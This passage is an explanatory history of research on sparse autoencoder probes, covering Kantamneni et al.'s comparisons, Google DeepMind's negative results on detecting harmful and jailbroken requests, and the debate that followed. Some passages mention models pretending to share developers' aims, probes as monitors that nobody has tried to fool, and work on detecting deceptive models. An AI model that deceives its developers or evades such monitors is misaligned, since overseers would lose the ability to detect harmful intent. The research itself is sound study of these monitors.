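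They ranked latents as SAEBench's sparse probing test does, but gave the classifier the top 100 for each dataset. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and compared this SAE probe with the best of five methods applied to raw activations. The SAE probe won 27% of these comparisons, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. It lost more often than it won, and the margins of both its wins and its losses were largest when there was little training data.

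SAE probes looked better when the training labels were noisy. When Kantamneni and Engels flipped 30% of the labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets, and on over 60% with more noise. The gains were largest on datasets that ask whether a text contains a particular phrase, such as "living room", for which the SAE often has a single suitable latent. They found no advantage when one answer was much more common than the other, or when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

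The post, whose title described SAE probing as good for "Absolutely something!", presented SAE probes as an additional tool, not a replacement. Its reasoning was that a method that wins a quarter of the time can still be worth having if one can tell when to use it.

### The quiver of arrows

The trouble with this argument is that Kantamneni and Engels had counted wins on the test data. Someone building a classifier has to choose a method before seeing how it does on the test. The paper that followed, by Kantamneni et al., therefore asks how much better off such a person would be with SAE probes among the options. The team called the design a "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method one could use:

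1. Train the five baselines: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network.
2. Choose the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data, which come from the examples available for training, and record its AUROC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the list and choose again in the same way.
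4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain from having SAE probes is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{test}}\Big(\underset{p \in B \cup S}{\arg\max}\; A_{\text{val}}(p)\Big) - A_{\text{test}}\Big(\underset{p \in B}{\arg\max}\; A_{\text{val}}(p)\Big)$$

where $A$ is the AUROC. The numbers below are invented, but they show why this can give a different answer from counting wins.

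| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The SAE probe beats both baselines on the test data, so the old method would count a win for it. But logistic regression scores highest on the validation data whether or not the SAE probe is included, so the practitioner would choose it either way and the gain is zero. If the SAE probe had scored 0.92 on validation, the practitioner would have switched to it and gained 0.03. If its test score had then been only 0.85, switching would have lowered the result by 0.03.

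Some of the wins in the first post were probably luck. The post used 300 test examples per dataset. If those split evenly between "yes" and "no", an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of nearly 0.02. Two probes scored on the same examples share part of that error, but small differences between them can still be due to chance.

The design has its own weaknesses. With only two or three training examples, the team had none to set aside for validation, so it scored methods on the same examples used to train them. Many methods got perfect scores, and the team broke ties in favor of SAE probes. With so few examples, the quiver is therefore close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and a baseline. Including several SAE probes also raises the chance of selecting one that has merely overfitted. The team checked for this by comparing the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the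 SAE probe still did worse.

### Four difficult conditions

The paper used 113 datasets, nearly twice as many as the post. (They later became a benchmark in their own right, *sae-probes*.) The team tried to include hard questions, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. It trained SAE probes on 16 or 128 latents and tested them in four conditions where an ordinary probe might struggle:

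- few examples, from 2 to 1,024;
- unbalanced classes, with "yes" making up between 5% and 95% of the examples;
- wrong labels, up to half of them;
- test data from a different source or in a different form.

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them. The team repeated the first three with Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs from another group, and got the same result.

The change of method mattered most for label noise, which had been the best case for SAEs. SAE probes still had the highest test score on many of the noisy datasets. But in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels wrote that validation scores could not reliably identify those datasets, and that their earlier successes there were "probably correct by chance". This may be slightly too harsh a judgment of their first result. Someone who knew that the task was to spot a particular phrase might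 sensibly choose an SAE probe without consulting the validation data, and the quiver method doesn't account for that kind of knowledge. This use would be narrow, though, because it is easier to search for the phrase directly.

The failures on unfamiliar data were more informative. In one dataset, the task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room", and one latent does this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test texts into French, the latent's AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. In the first post, Kantamneni and Engels had seen the same thing with "control group" and blamed it on Gemma Scope's mostly English training data. Anthropic had found the opposite with its translated bioweapons prompts, but it used a different model, different SAEs and a different way of pooling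 tokens, so it's hard to say which of these made the difference.

The team also considered the explanation that the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. It asked o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to rank eight latents from the "living room" probe by how relevant their descriptions seemed, so that it could drop the least relevant. Pruning helped on two of the three datasets where the team tried it, but the gains were small compared with the accuracy the probes had lost. The latent that o1 ranked last, for laboratory equipment and materials, did best of the eight on the French texts, with an AUROC of 0.65.

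Newer SAEs did not help much either. The team ran the same tests on eight designs that the SAEBench group had trained on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU SAE to the Matryoshka SAE. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Pooling over tokens

Up to this point, every probe in the paper had used only the last token of a text. Anthropic's classifiers had done best with max-pooling, so the team tried that too, starting with the SAE probes. This raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes on their own beat the last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%.

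But the baselines still used only one token, while the SAE probes used all of them. A fair baseline needed a way to combine tokens other than max-pooling raw activations, as Anthropic had done. A latent's highest value shows whether its concept came up anywhere in the text, but a single entry of a raw activation usually mixes many concepts, and its highest value could come from any of them.

The team used attention pooling, the approach that Anthropic's researchers had mentioned but not tested. If $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$, the probe's output is

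$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, as an ordinary linear probe does, and the vector $q$ sets how much each token's score counts. Training adjusts both, so a probe trained to detect hate speech can learn, for example, to give insults more weight. The probe needs only these two vectors, each as long as an activation.

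These are AUROC scores on four of the datasets, with an SAE that has about 408 active latents per token:

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Happy tweets | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Physical common sense | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

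On the first three, the max-pooled SAE probe beat the ordinary probe, but the last column suggests that most of the benefit came from using the whole text. Pooling can also hurt performance, as it did on the common-sense questions, so the team used validation scores to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both kinds of probe. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%.

These percentages come from few datasets. Kantamneni et al. described the sample as 60 datasets but listed scores for 46, and the three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The drop from 9 to 4 is a difference of only five datasets, but it still illustrates how a weak baseline can produce a result, since nothing about the SAE changed between the two figures.

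The team thought this might explain Anthropic's favourable finding but could not check without Anthropic's data. Alternatively, the bioweapons prompts may have been among the few datasets on which SAE probes perform better.

A second favourable result raised the same issue, because its baselines also read a single token. Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets when the probes pooled over tokens, used every latent, and recorded only whether a latent fired above a threshold. When Kantamneni et al. tried the threshold in their own pooled experiment, it made the SAE probes worse.

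### Finding mistakes in datasets

The first post's most enthusiastic claims were about using SAE probes to inspect data. One of its datasets mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT, and a single latent separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.8. That latent fired mainly on full stops. In this dataset the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

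Kantamneni and Engels had assumed that only an SAE could have revealed this flaw, because an ordinary probe is a long list of weights with no description attached. At Nanda's suggestion, they checked this by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and looking at which tokens scored highest. Most were punctuation marks, so the ordinary probe also revealed the flaw.

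The other main example was CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco." To check the labels, the team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences. The majority judgment differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them. When CoLA's creators had asked linguistics students to judge the sentences, the disagreement was 13%. The 25% figure may be too high. In the first post, Kantamneni and Engels noted that the models' answers depended on how the prompt was worded, and the final prompt also required correct punctuation.

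The ordinary probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, including "In front of them happen." The single latent still classified much better than the ordinary probe on the sentences where the language models disagreed with CoLA. But a probe that has learned CoLA's labels faithfully is bound to do badly where those labels are wrong, so this gap doesn't by itself show an advantage for the SAE. Judged by the models' labels, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate over all 1,000 sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

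Kantamneni and Engels still thought this kind of work was the best current case for SAEs. They had first found both problems with the SAE, which was also much easier to use because Neuronpedia already had a page describing each latent, with examples. They also expected the Pile check to miss some flaws, because an ordinary probe has only one direction and its highest-scoring tokens mostly reflect the strongest feature in that direction. With an SAE probe, a researcher can also look at the second and third most important latents. They suggested that a benchmark with a tight time limit might show this advantage, but did not build one.

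But the descriptions are not always reliable. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.99, but GPT-4o's description of it was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

Marks, whose SHIFT method had used an SAE to remove this kind of shortcut, later said the ordinary probe's success was one of the results that had lowered his opinion of SAEs. He added that running a probe over a large body of text to see what it responds to is arguably interpretability research too. On that view, the result made SAEs look weaker relative to another interpretability method but did little to discredit the field as a whole.

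### Retitling the post

In February 2025 Kantamneni and Engels added a note to the top of their original post saying that their results were now "substantially more negative". In it they rejected their November claim that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit". They also changed the title, but left the old title and the original text on the page.

| | Post, November 2024 | Paper, February 2025 |
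|---|---|---|
| Datasets | About 60 | 113 |
| Main question | How often does an SAE probe win? | Does having SAE probes available improve the result? |
| Scores used to choose between methods | Test | Validation |
| Pooling over tokens | Not tested | Tested, with an attention-pooled baseline |
| Dataset mistakes | Found with latents | Found with latents and with ordinary probes |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which an SAE result looked promising, the pair worked hard on a baseline, and the improvement disappeared. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" They had also made the early version public, whereas most researchers who discover a better baseline halfway through a project never publish the first comparison.

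One reader doubted that even a perfect SAE would win this contest, and thought it unfair to use layer 20 for every dataset, since the team had chosen it because it was best on average for the baselines. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, an ordinary probe can still detect it at layer 20 by combining many weak clues, while an SAE probe with 16 latents cannot. The reader proposed adding every method at several layers to the quiver. Someone replying in the same thread conceded that the choice favored ordinary probes somewhat, but expected it to make little difference. The SAEs had also received some advantage, because the team used test scores from the ordinary, non-difficult condition to decide which SAEs to use and how many latents to give each probe.

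Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, later argued that evaluations like this one may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data that resemble the training data. But Kantamneni et al. flipped up to half of their labels and translated some of their test texts into French, so the criticism describes their study poorly. They made a better criticism themselves, that success at probing is still only a proxy for whether SAEs are useful. They presented the paper as one carefully measured data point rather than a verdict on SAEs in general.

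Engels later compiled a list of about 50 strange findings about language models for interpretability researchers to try to explain. He said he did this partly because of the "somewhat disappointing" performance of SAEs on downstream tasks. He thought it would be important to know if linear probes or careful experiments with prompts explained the findings better than mechanistic interpretability did.

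## Google DeepMind's negative results post (March 2025)

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who co-wrote Kantamneni et al., were also running a probing test with their own team at Google DeepMind to see whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. SAEs did worse than linear probes. The team published the result on 26 March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a collection of findings that it had not thought suitable for a paper. In the post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also announced that the team would put less effort into SAE research, and gave the experiment as only one of several reasons.

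### The standard for success

The team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked. One hope was that latents would match the true concepts inside a model. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were far from this, and were not sure such concepts exist. A more modest hope was that researchers might still learn from an imperfect picture of a model, for example, that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. But nobody could yet check whether SAE research was getting closer to this second goal.

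The DeepMind team looked for smaller benefits that SAEs could provide now, reasoning that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, "they should enable us to do something new today". They wanted a downstream task that other people care about, that has an objective measure, and on which SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. They also wanted a fair comparison with well-built baselines.

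Casper had asked for much the same in 2024, but the DeepMind standard was slightly more lenient. An SAE that only came close to beating the baseline would also get credit, as long as it worked in a substantially different way. If SAEs failed at the task, it could still be used to test future ones, as the unlearning task from Farrell and colleagues had been in SAEBench.

### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

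Because linear probes are supervised, the team expected them to win on familiar data. It was less sure about jailbreaks that a probe had never seen. (A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.)

Smith and colleagues divided what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the training examples, by chance. A spurious correlation also holds in fresh examples from the same source, but fails when the source changes. The true signal holds everywhere. An early version of the team's data contained a spurious correlation, because some of the harmless prompts were questions while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A probe could have learned to treat question marks as evidence that a prompt was harmless, and would then have failed on harmful questions.

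A dense probe can easily make such mistakes. It has 3,584 weights, one for each entry in a Gemma 2 9B activation, and the team had 4,046 training examples. With numbers that close, a linear classifier can usually separate two classes perfectly even if the labels are random. A probe on five latents has only five weights and a threshold.

The team also assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would represent each one with a latent or a small cluster of latents. If so, a sparse probe would use those latents and few others.

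### The data and the probes

The familiar data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse such requests, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the team used different sources and different ways of disguising prompts.

| | Familiar data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
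| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
| Harmless uses of a harmful text | Counting its words, ignoring it as one item in a list | Repeating it in capitals, finding synonyms |

The labels recorded what the user wanted, so a harmful request was still labeled harmful even if the jailbreak got the model to comply. The last row of the table poses the opposite problem, because a prompt asking how many words a dangerous request contains looks much like the request itself but doesn't ask for help with it. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the final test harder.

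All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Max-pooling generally worked best, but reading a single token, the marker at the end of the user's message, did about as well. Pooling had helped more in Anthropic's bioweapons study. Smith and colleagues suggested that Gemma's activations at that marker already contained the model's information about the request.

They compared four kinds of probe:

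- a dense linear probe on the raw activation;
- the single latent that worked best;
- a sparse probe on between 2 and 50 latents;
- a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

The DeepMind team chose the latents for the sparse probes in two ways. One method ranked latents by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless prompts, as SAEBench does. The other fitted a regression with an L1 penalty, then a second regression without the penalty on the latents with nonzero weights. The two methods gave similar results.

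### Results

The dense probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the OOD data. The best single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training set, although the best one from an improved SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. Sparse probes on several latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on OOD ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team later wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that its prediction "by and large seems to have been false".

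The post is inconsistent about how many latents a sparse probe needs. In the summary, Smith and colleagues wrote that fitting the training set takes about 20. In the results section, they wrote that five or more largely closed the gap to the dense probe. Both can be true if five latents close most of the gap and twenty close the rest, but the figures give only a rough idea of how widely the SAE spreads the concept across latents.

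The fourth probe helps to show where the SAE went wrong. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the reconstruction the score

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

so it can draw on every active latent at once. If it does worse than a probe on the raw activation, a limit on the number of latents cannot be the reason. The table shows how much performance the team lost by using the reconstruction.

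| SAE | Training | Familiar test data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the probe performed almost as well on the SAE's reconstruction as on the raw activation. If the OOD figures are differences in AUROC, the original SAE lowered the score on new prompts from 0.999 to about 0.95. A probe on the raw activation would then rank a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about once in 1,000 pairs, and a probe on the reconstruction would do so about once in 20. The SAE apparently kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but lost some that was needed for new ones.

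The nearly perfect baseline also limits what this test can show about SAEs. The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. The OOD set contained only two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations, a small sample of the ways prompts can vary, however many examples it included. Smith and colleagues said they could not confidently extrapolate to all OOD settings.

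The DeepMind team was surprised by how well the linear probe did, and thought developers could use such probes as cheap monitors. Nanda later explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the jailbreaks kept Gemma from refusing the request but not from representing it as harmful, so a probe on an earlier layer could still detect the harm. But he thought the 99.9% figure would impress people more than it should, because almost nobody had yet tried to write prompts that fool a probe.

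### Attempts to give SAEs a fair chance

After the first disappointing results, the team suspected that its SAEs were unsuited to the task. It had trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, never on conversations in which the model replied. The team therefore used real chats to train new SAEs and to finetune the old ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and according to the post's summary, finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

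Other changes made no clear difference. The team tried resetting some latents before finetuning, in case no latents were free to learn about chats. It also added the probing prompts to the SAE's training data. Smith and colleagues found it curious that so few changes made a difference, and wondered whether a larger probing dataset would have revealed more.

While comparing these SAEs, the team changed the way it averaged autointerp scores. Most researchers count every latent equally, so a few uninterpretable latents hardly affect the average even if they fire all the time. The team weighted each latent's score $s_i$ by how often it fires, $f_i$:

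$$\frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Suppose 900 latents each score 0.8 and fire on 0.1% of tokens, while 100 others score 0 and fire on 20%. The plain average is 0.72, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.03, which is closer to what someone would find by looking at the latents active on an ordinary sentence.

The team used this measure to assess a new training penalty for latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens. A commenter asked why anyone would want to remove such latents, since some might represent something real. A team member replied that an improvised training method is fine as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about. The commenter agreed, but did not think autointerp measured that. The team had not tried the new penalty on a downstream task.

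SAEs did help the team inspect its data. The team found the problem with question marks because a latent that seemed to respond to them was among the best at separating the two sets. It also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed all of these differences before training the final probes. Smith and colleagues admitted that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. They thought they could probably have found the problems without an SAE, as Kantamneni et al. had. They still saw an advantage in SAEs, because researchers can use a small model that has good ones to check data intended for a larger model that has none.

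### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited negative results from Kantamneni et al. on probing, Farrell et al. on unlearning, and Wu et al. on steering. Members of the team had co-written the first two papers, while the third came from an outside group. The post also mentions work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

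The rest of the team's case was that SAEs had known flaws and few successes. The flaws included absorption, latents that are hard to interpret when they fire weakly, and latents that miss cases they should respond to. Most of the successes with clear baselines seemed niche or contrived, such as the Benchify project, where the SAE had to recognise something as simple as a regular expression. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines".

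That argument depends on how hard people had looked for successes. Most SAE research had aimed at better reconstruction, and only a handful of groups had made careful comparisons with strong baselines. But the people who had looked included some with the most reason to hope for a good result, which makes the lack of successes more informative than one would expect from so few studies.

The team thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in them. But it did not think "that SAEs are useless or that no one should work on them". It still expected them to help with exploratory debugging, and saw encouraging signs for their use in auditing, generating hypotheses about labelled text, and removing concepts from image generators.

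Smith and colleagues also did not claim to know which flaws were permanent. They wanted SAE researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and more time working out why SAEs fail on tasks. They cited the Matryoshka SAE as a small change that had made real progress on a known problem. They also wanted SAEs that needed less compute, because a somewhat worse dictionary could be good enough for practical work. The team planned to work on other subjects for the time being, such as models trained to deceive, but said it might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the main problems.

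### Marks's objections

The post started an argument on X. Tom McGrath of Goodfire wrote that he valued SAEs because they learn without labels, which he considered the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and break down an activation completely. He still thought the first was promising, and said the experiment had tested the other two.

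Marks thought it had tested neither. Even if an SAE fully broke down every activation into concepts that people understand, he would not necessarily expect a sparse probe on its latents to generalise much better than a dense one. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He was grateful for the experiment, but considered this a claim about classification in general, and one with fairly weak arguments for it. If the result counted against anything, he thought, it counted against interpretability as a whole, in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help.

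Nanda answered that he had changed his mind because SAEs had failed on several tasks, flaws had been found in them, and their successes were niche, not because of this experiment alone. The team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. But Nanda thought that anyone who justifies SAEs by their usefulness has to show that they help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAEs had come a close second, but he took the size of the gap to mean that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept inside the model or because the SAEs were bad.

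Marks accepted many of these reasons but argued that they don't all count against SAEs in particular. Poor reconstruction and blurry latents do, but a strong baseline that doesn't involve interpretability counts against the whole field, because it means that people need interpretability less than they thought. In his own work at Anthropic, where teams had tried to discover a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to using an SAE. This suggested to him that understanding training data was easier than he had realised. He put linear probes used only as classifiers in the same category, since using one doesn't require understanding anything about the model.

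Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, agreed with most of this. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had largely moved to other work on model internals and evaluations. He still thought SAEs had delivered little compared with what the field had invested in them. Marks's and Nanda's views are compatible, since Marks was asking what the result implies about SAEs relative to other interpretability methods, while Nanda was mainly asking whether it still made sense for so many people to work on them.

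Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which a person inspects the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. The DeepMind team came close to running this test. Its SAE had revealed spurious correlations in the dataset, but the team used that knowledge to clean the data for every probe. It could instead have kept the flawed data, removed the suspicious latents from the SAE probe, and compared the result with a dense probe trained on the same data. Smith and colleagues wrote that dense probes would "presumably" have learned the spurious correlations, so they do not seem to have measured this.

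During the exchange, Marks complained of bad judgement in the choice of tasks and promised to write more about it. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he asked researchers to beat the best other methods "in a fair fight", with all methods working under the same restrictions. The problem itself could be artificial. This standard is stricter than DeepMind's because it requires a win, but looser because it allows toy problems. He argued that a method which solves a problem no other method can solve is less likely to rest on an illusion, even if nobody needs the solution.

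In a further post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he argued that interpretability is unlikely to beat other methods when a behaviour is easy to produce and detect, because ordinary training on examples already works well there. He listed accurate classifiers among the unpromising goals. By this rule, interpretability was unlikely to have an advantage on a task with thousands of labelled harmful prompts. Nanda had already agreed during the exchange that the choice of tasks could be much better, and had asked for suggestions.

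### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

Smith and colleagues had similar doubts. In hindsight, they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They offered four possible explanations for the result:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, even for a perfect SAE.
2. It may be one, but the SAE learned those concepts badly.
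3. The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions.
4. The SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The team guessed that several of these were true at once. The second and third would mean better SAEs could help, while the first could be a fundamental problem. The fourth suggests removing misleading latents, which the team thought it had in effect already done by cleaning the data.

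A commenter on the post went further, arguing that latents not only lose information but are also nearly linear functions of the activation, so a probe on them can learn only some of what a linear probe can. This is right for a single JumpReLU latent, which exceeds a given level exactly when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds some threshold. A linear probe reading the same token could therefore make all the same decisions as a probe on that latent. But it would not always learn to do so, and the team had hoped that a sparse probe would be more likely to pick the right rule.

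With two or more latents, the commenter's argument no longer holds exactly. Suppose an activation has two entries, and three concepts produce $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The first point lies halfway between the other two, so any linear score for it is the average of theirs, and no linear probe can rank it above both. A linear probe on two latents, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, can do so because both are zero only for the first concept.

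A year later, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, showed that superposition creates cases like this. They made artificial activations from a known dictionary and tested classifiers on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. Accuracy on new combinations was about 97%, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, when they used the true dictionary and a slow method that computes each activation's code from scratch. A dictionary learned by a classical algorithm gave 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but this advantage disappeared when there were many more than 500 concepts. Ordinary SAEs had no consistent advantage at any size. Using the slow method with an SAE's dictionary did not help either, so the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned.

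This is some evidence against Marks's doubt that a perfect SAE would help, but the data were designed to fit the superposition hypothesis. The label also depended on a single concept, so the experiment cannot show whether a dictionary could isolate harmful intent. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the slow method with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% over eight datasets, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. Those tests used familiar data, where a linear probe is hard to beat.

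The commenter also argued that a model's concepts may differ from ours. An SAE might correctly find what the commenter called "schmarmful" intent, a concept that matches the dataset's definition of harmful intent 98% of the time. A probe on that latent would fail on the remaining cases, even though the latent describes the model accurately. The SAE would then have succeeded for someone who wants to understand the model, but not for someone who wants to filter harmful requests. Smith and colleagues considered it a bad sign for SAEs if they do not isolate concepts that people need.

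The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. Two months after the post, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe on a few refusal-related latents this way. The probe did clearly better than a dense probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### An ordinary form of unsupervised learning

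In a comment on the post, Rajamanoharan compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and other standard unsupervised methods. He no longer expected them to discover the true directions that a model uses. Like clustering, they can give a useful first impression, but they may leave out important things or draw boundaries in odd places. Once someone has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also said that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simple methods when the concept was already known.

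Marks agreed with most of this but found it less disappointing. He realised that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards a complete and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and he thought they needed to revise their views. He had never relied on that hope himself. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version of it should already be useful.

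They also disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and suspected that Rajamanoharan and Nanda attributed nearly all of it to this. He saw more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data can separate good reasoning from bad. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its user believes, and the two could look identical in every example people can check. Another commenter doubted that this would come up often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

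Rajamanoharan was not even sure that SAEs are the best way to generate hypotheses. Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs often gave good enough explanations when his team tried them, and they don't require training an SAE.

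## Which negative results were published and heeded

Smith and colleagues posted their probing results on a forum because they didn't think the work would make a good paper. Many negative results are never posted anywhere. Other sciences have studied this problem, called publication bias, for decades. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found an effect, and journals are more likely to publish it, so the published record makes effects look larger and more common than they are.

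The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the file drawer problem in 1979. In his extreme case, none of the effects researchers are looking for exist, but with the usual 5% threshold for significance, one study in twenty finds an effect by chance. If journals print that study and the other nineteen stay in a drawer, readers see only successes.

Publication bias is hard to measure because nobody can count unpublished studies. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits avoided this problem by following 221 studies from a US programme that ran survey experiments for social scientists and kept a record of each one. Researchers were 40 percentage points more likely to publish strong results than null ones, and 60 points more likely to write them up. Many null results were therefore never submitted to a journal.

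In machine learning, weak baselines add to the problem. A new method usually has to beat existing ones to get into a conference, and its inventors have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach re-examined 18 neural methods for recommending things such as films, all from leading conferences, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

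Corrections of this kind can easily go unnoticed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, describe a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) that seemed to improve on the standard one. Another researcher found that the inventors had tuned the standard one badly, but documented this only on Twitter and said the field would not value a paper about it. A critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Schaeffer and his co-authors admit that they rely partly on anecdotes, because little peer-reviewed evidence exists about what happens to critiques.

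### How many there were

In February 2025, Kantamneni et al. wrote that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with downstream tasks. They knew of two, the factual-knowledge test by Chaudhary and Geiger and the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues. They also listed three successes: SHIFT, the Benchify project, and a 2024 study in which Smith and Brinkmann used SAEs to find undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer. Each success came from a close look at a single example, and some chose their baselines more carefully than others.

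The count of two was a little low, since it left out AxBench, published a few weeks earlier, and arguably the board-game study, in which linear probes beat every SAE. Even a generous count gives only a handful. Either people had run such tests and not reported the results, or hardly anyone had run them. Nobody can measure how many results went unreported, because SAE experiments have no register like the one Franco and her colleagues used. The lack of tests probably explains more. Few outsiders had a large SAE to test before Gemma Scope, and most people who trained SAEs were trying to improve reconstruction.

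There is one documented case of relevant findings that almost nobody used. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled a project that Dan Hendrycks had mentored in the summer 2023 cohort of MATS. The team compared several ways of finding a concept's direction in a model's activations, and tested each direction on classification, steering and removing knowledge. They wrote a forum post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, to establish baselines for this kind of work.

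According to the commenter, linear probes were great at classification but mostly picked up spurious correlations, and their directions were useless for steering or removal. Subtracting one class's average activation from the other's worked very well for both classification and steering. Principal components were worse at prediction but still quite good for steering. Apart from the forum post, these results appeared only as one figure in a later paper on representation engineering (reading and controlling a model through its activations), though the commenter thought the results should have had their own paper. The team had not tested SAEs, which Hoagy Cunningham was working on in the same MATS cohort.

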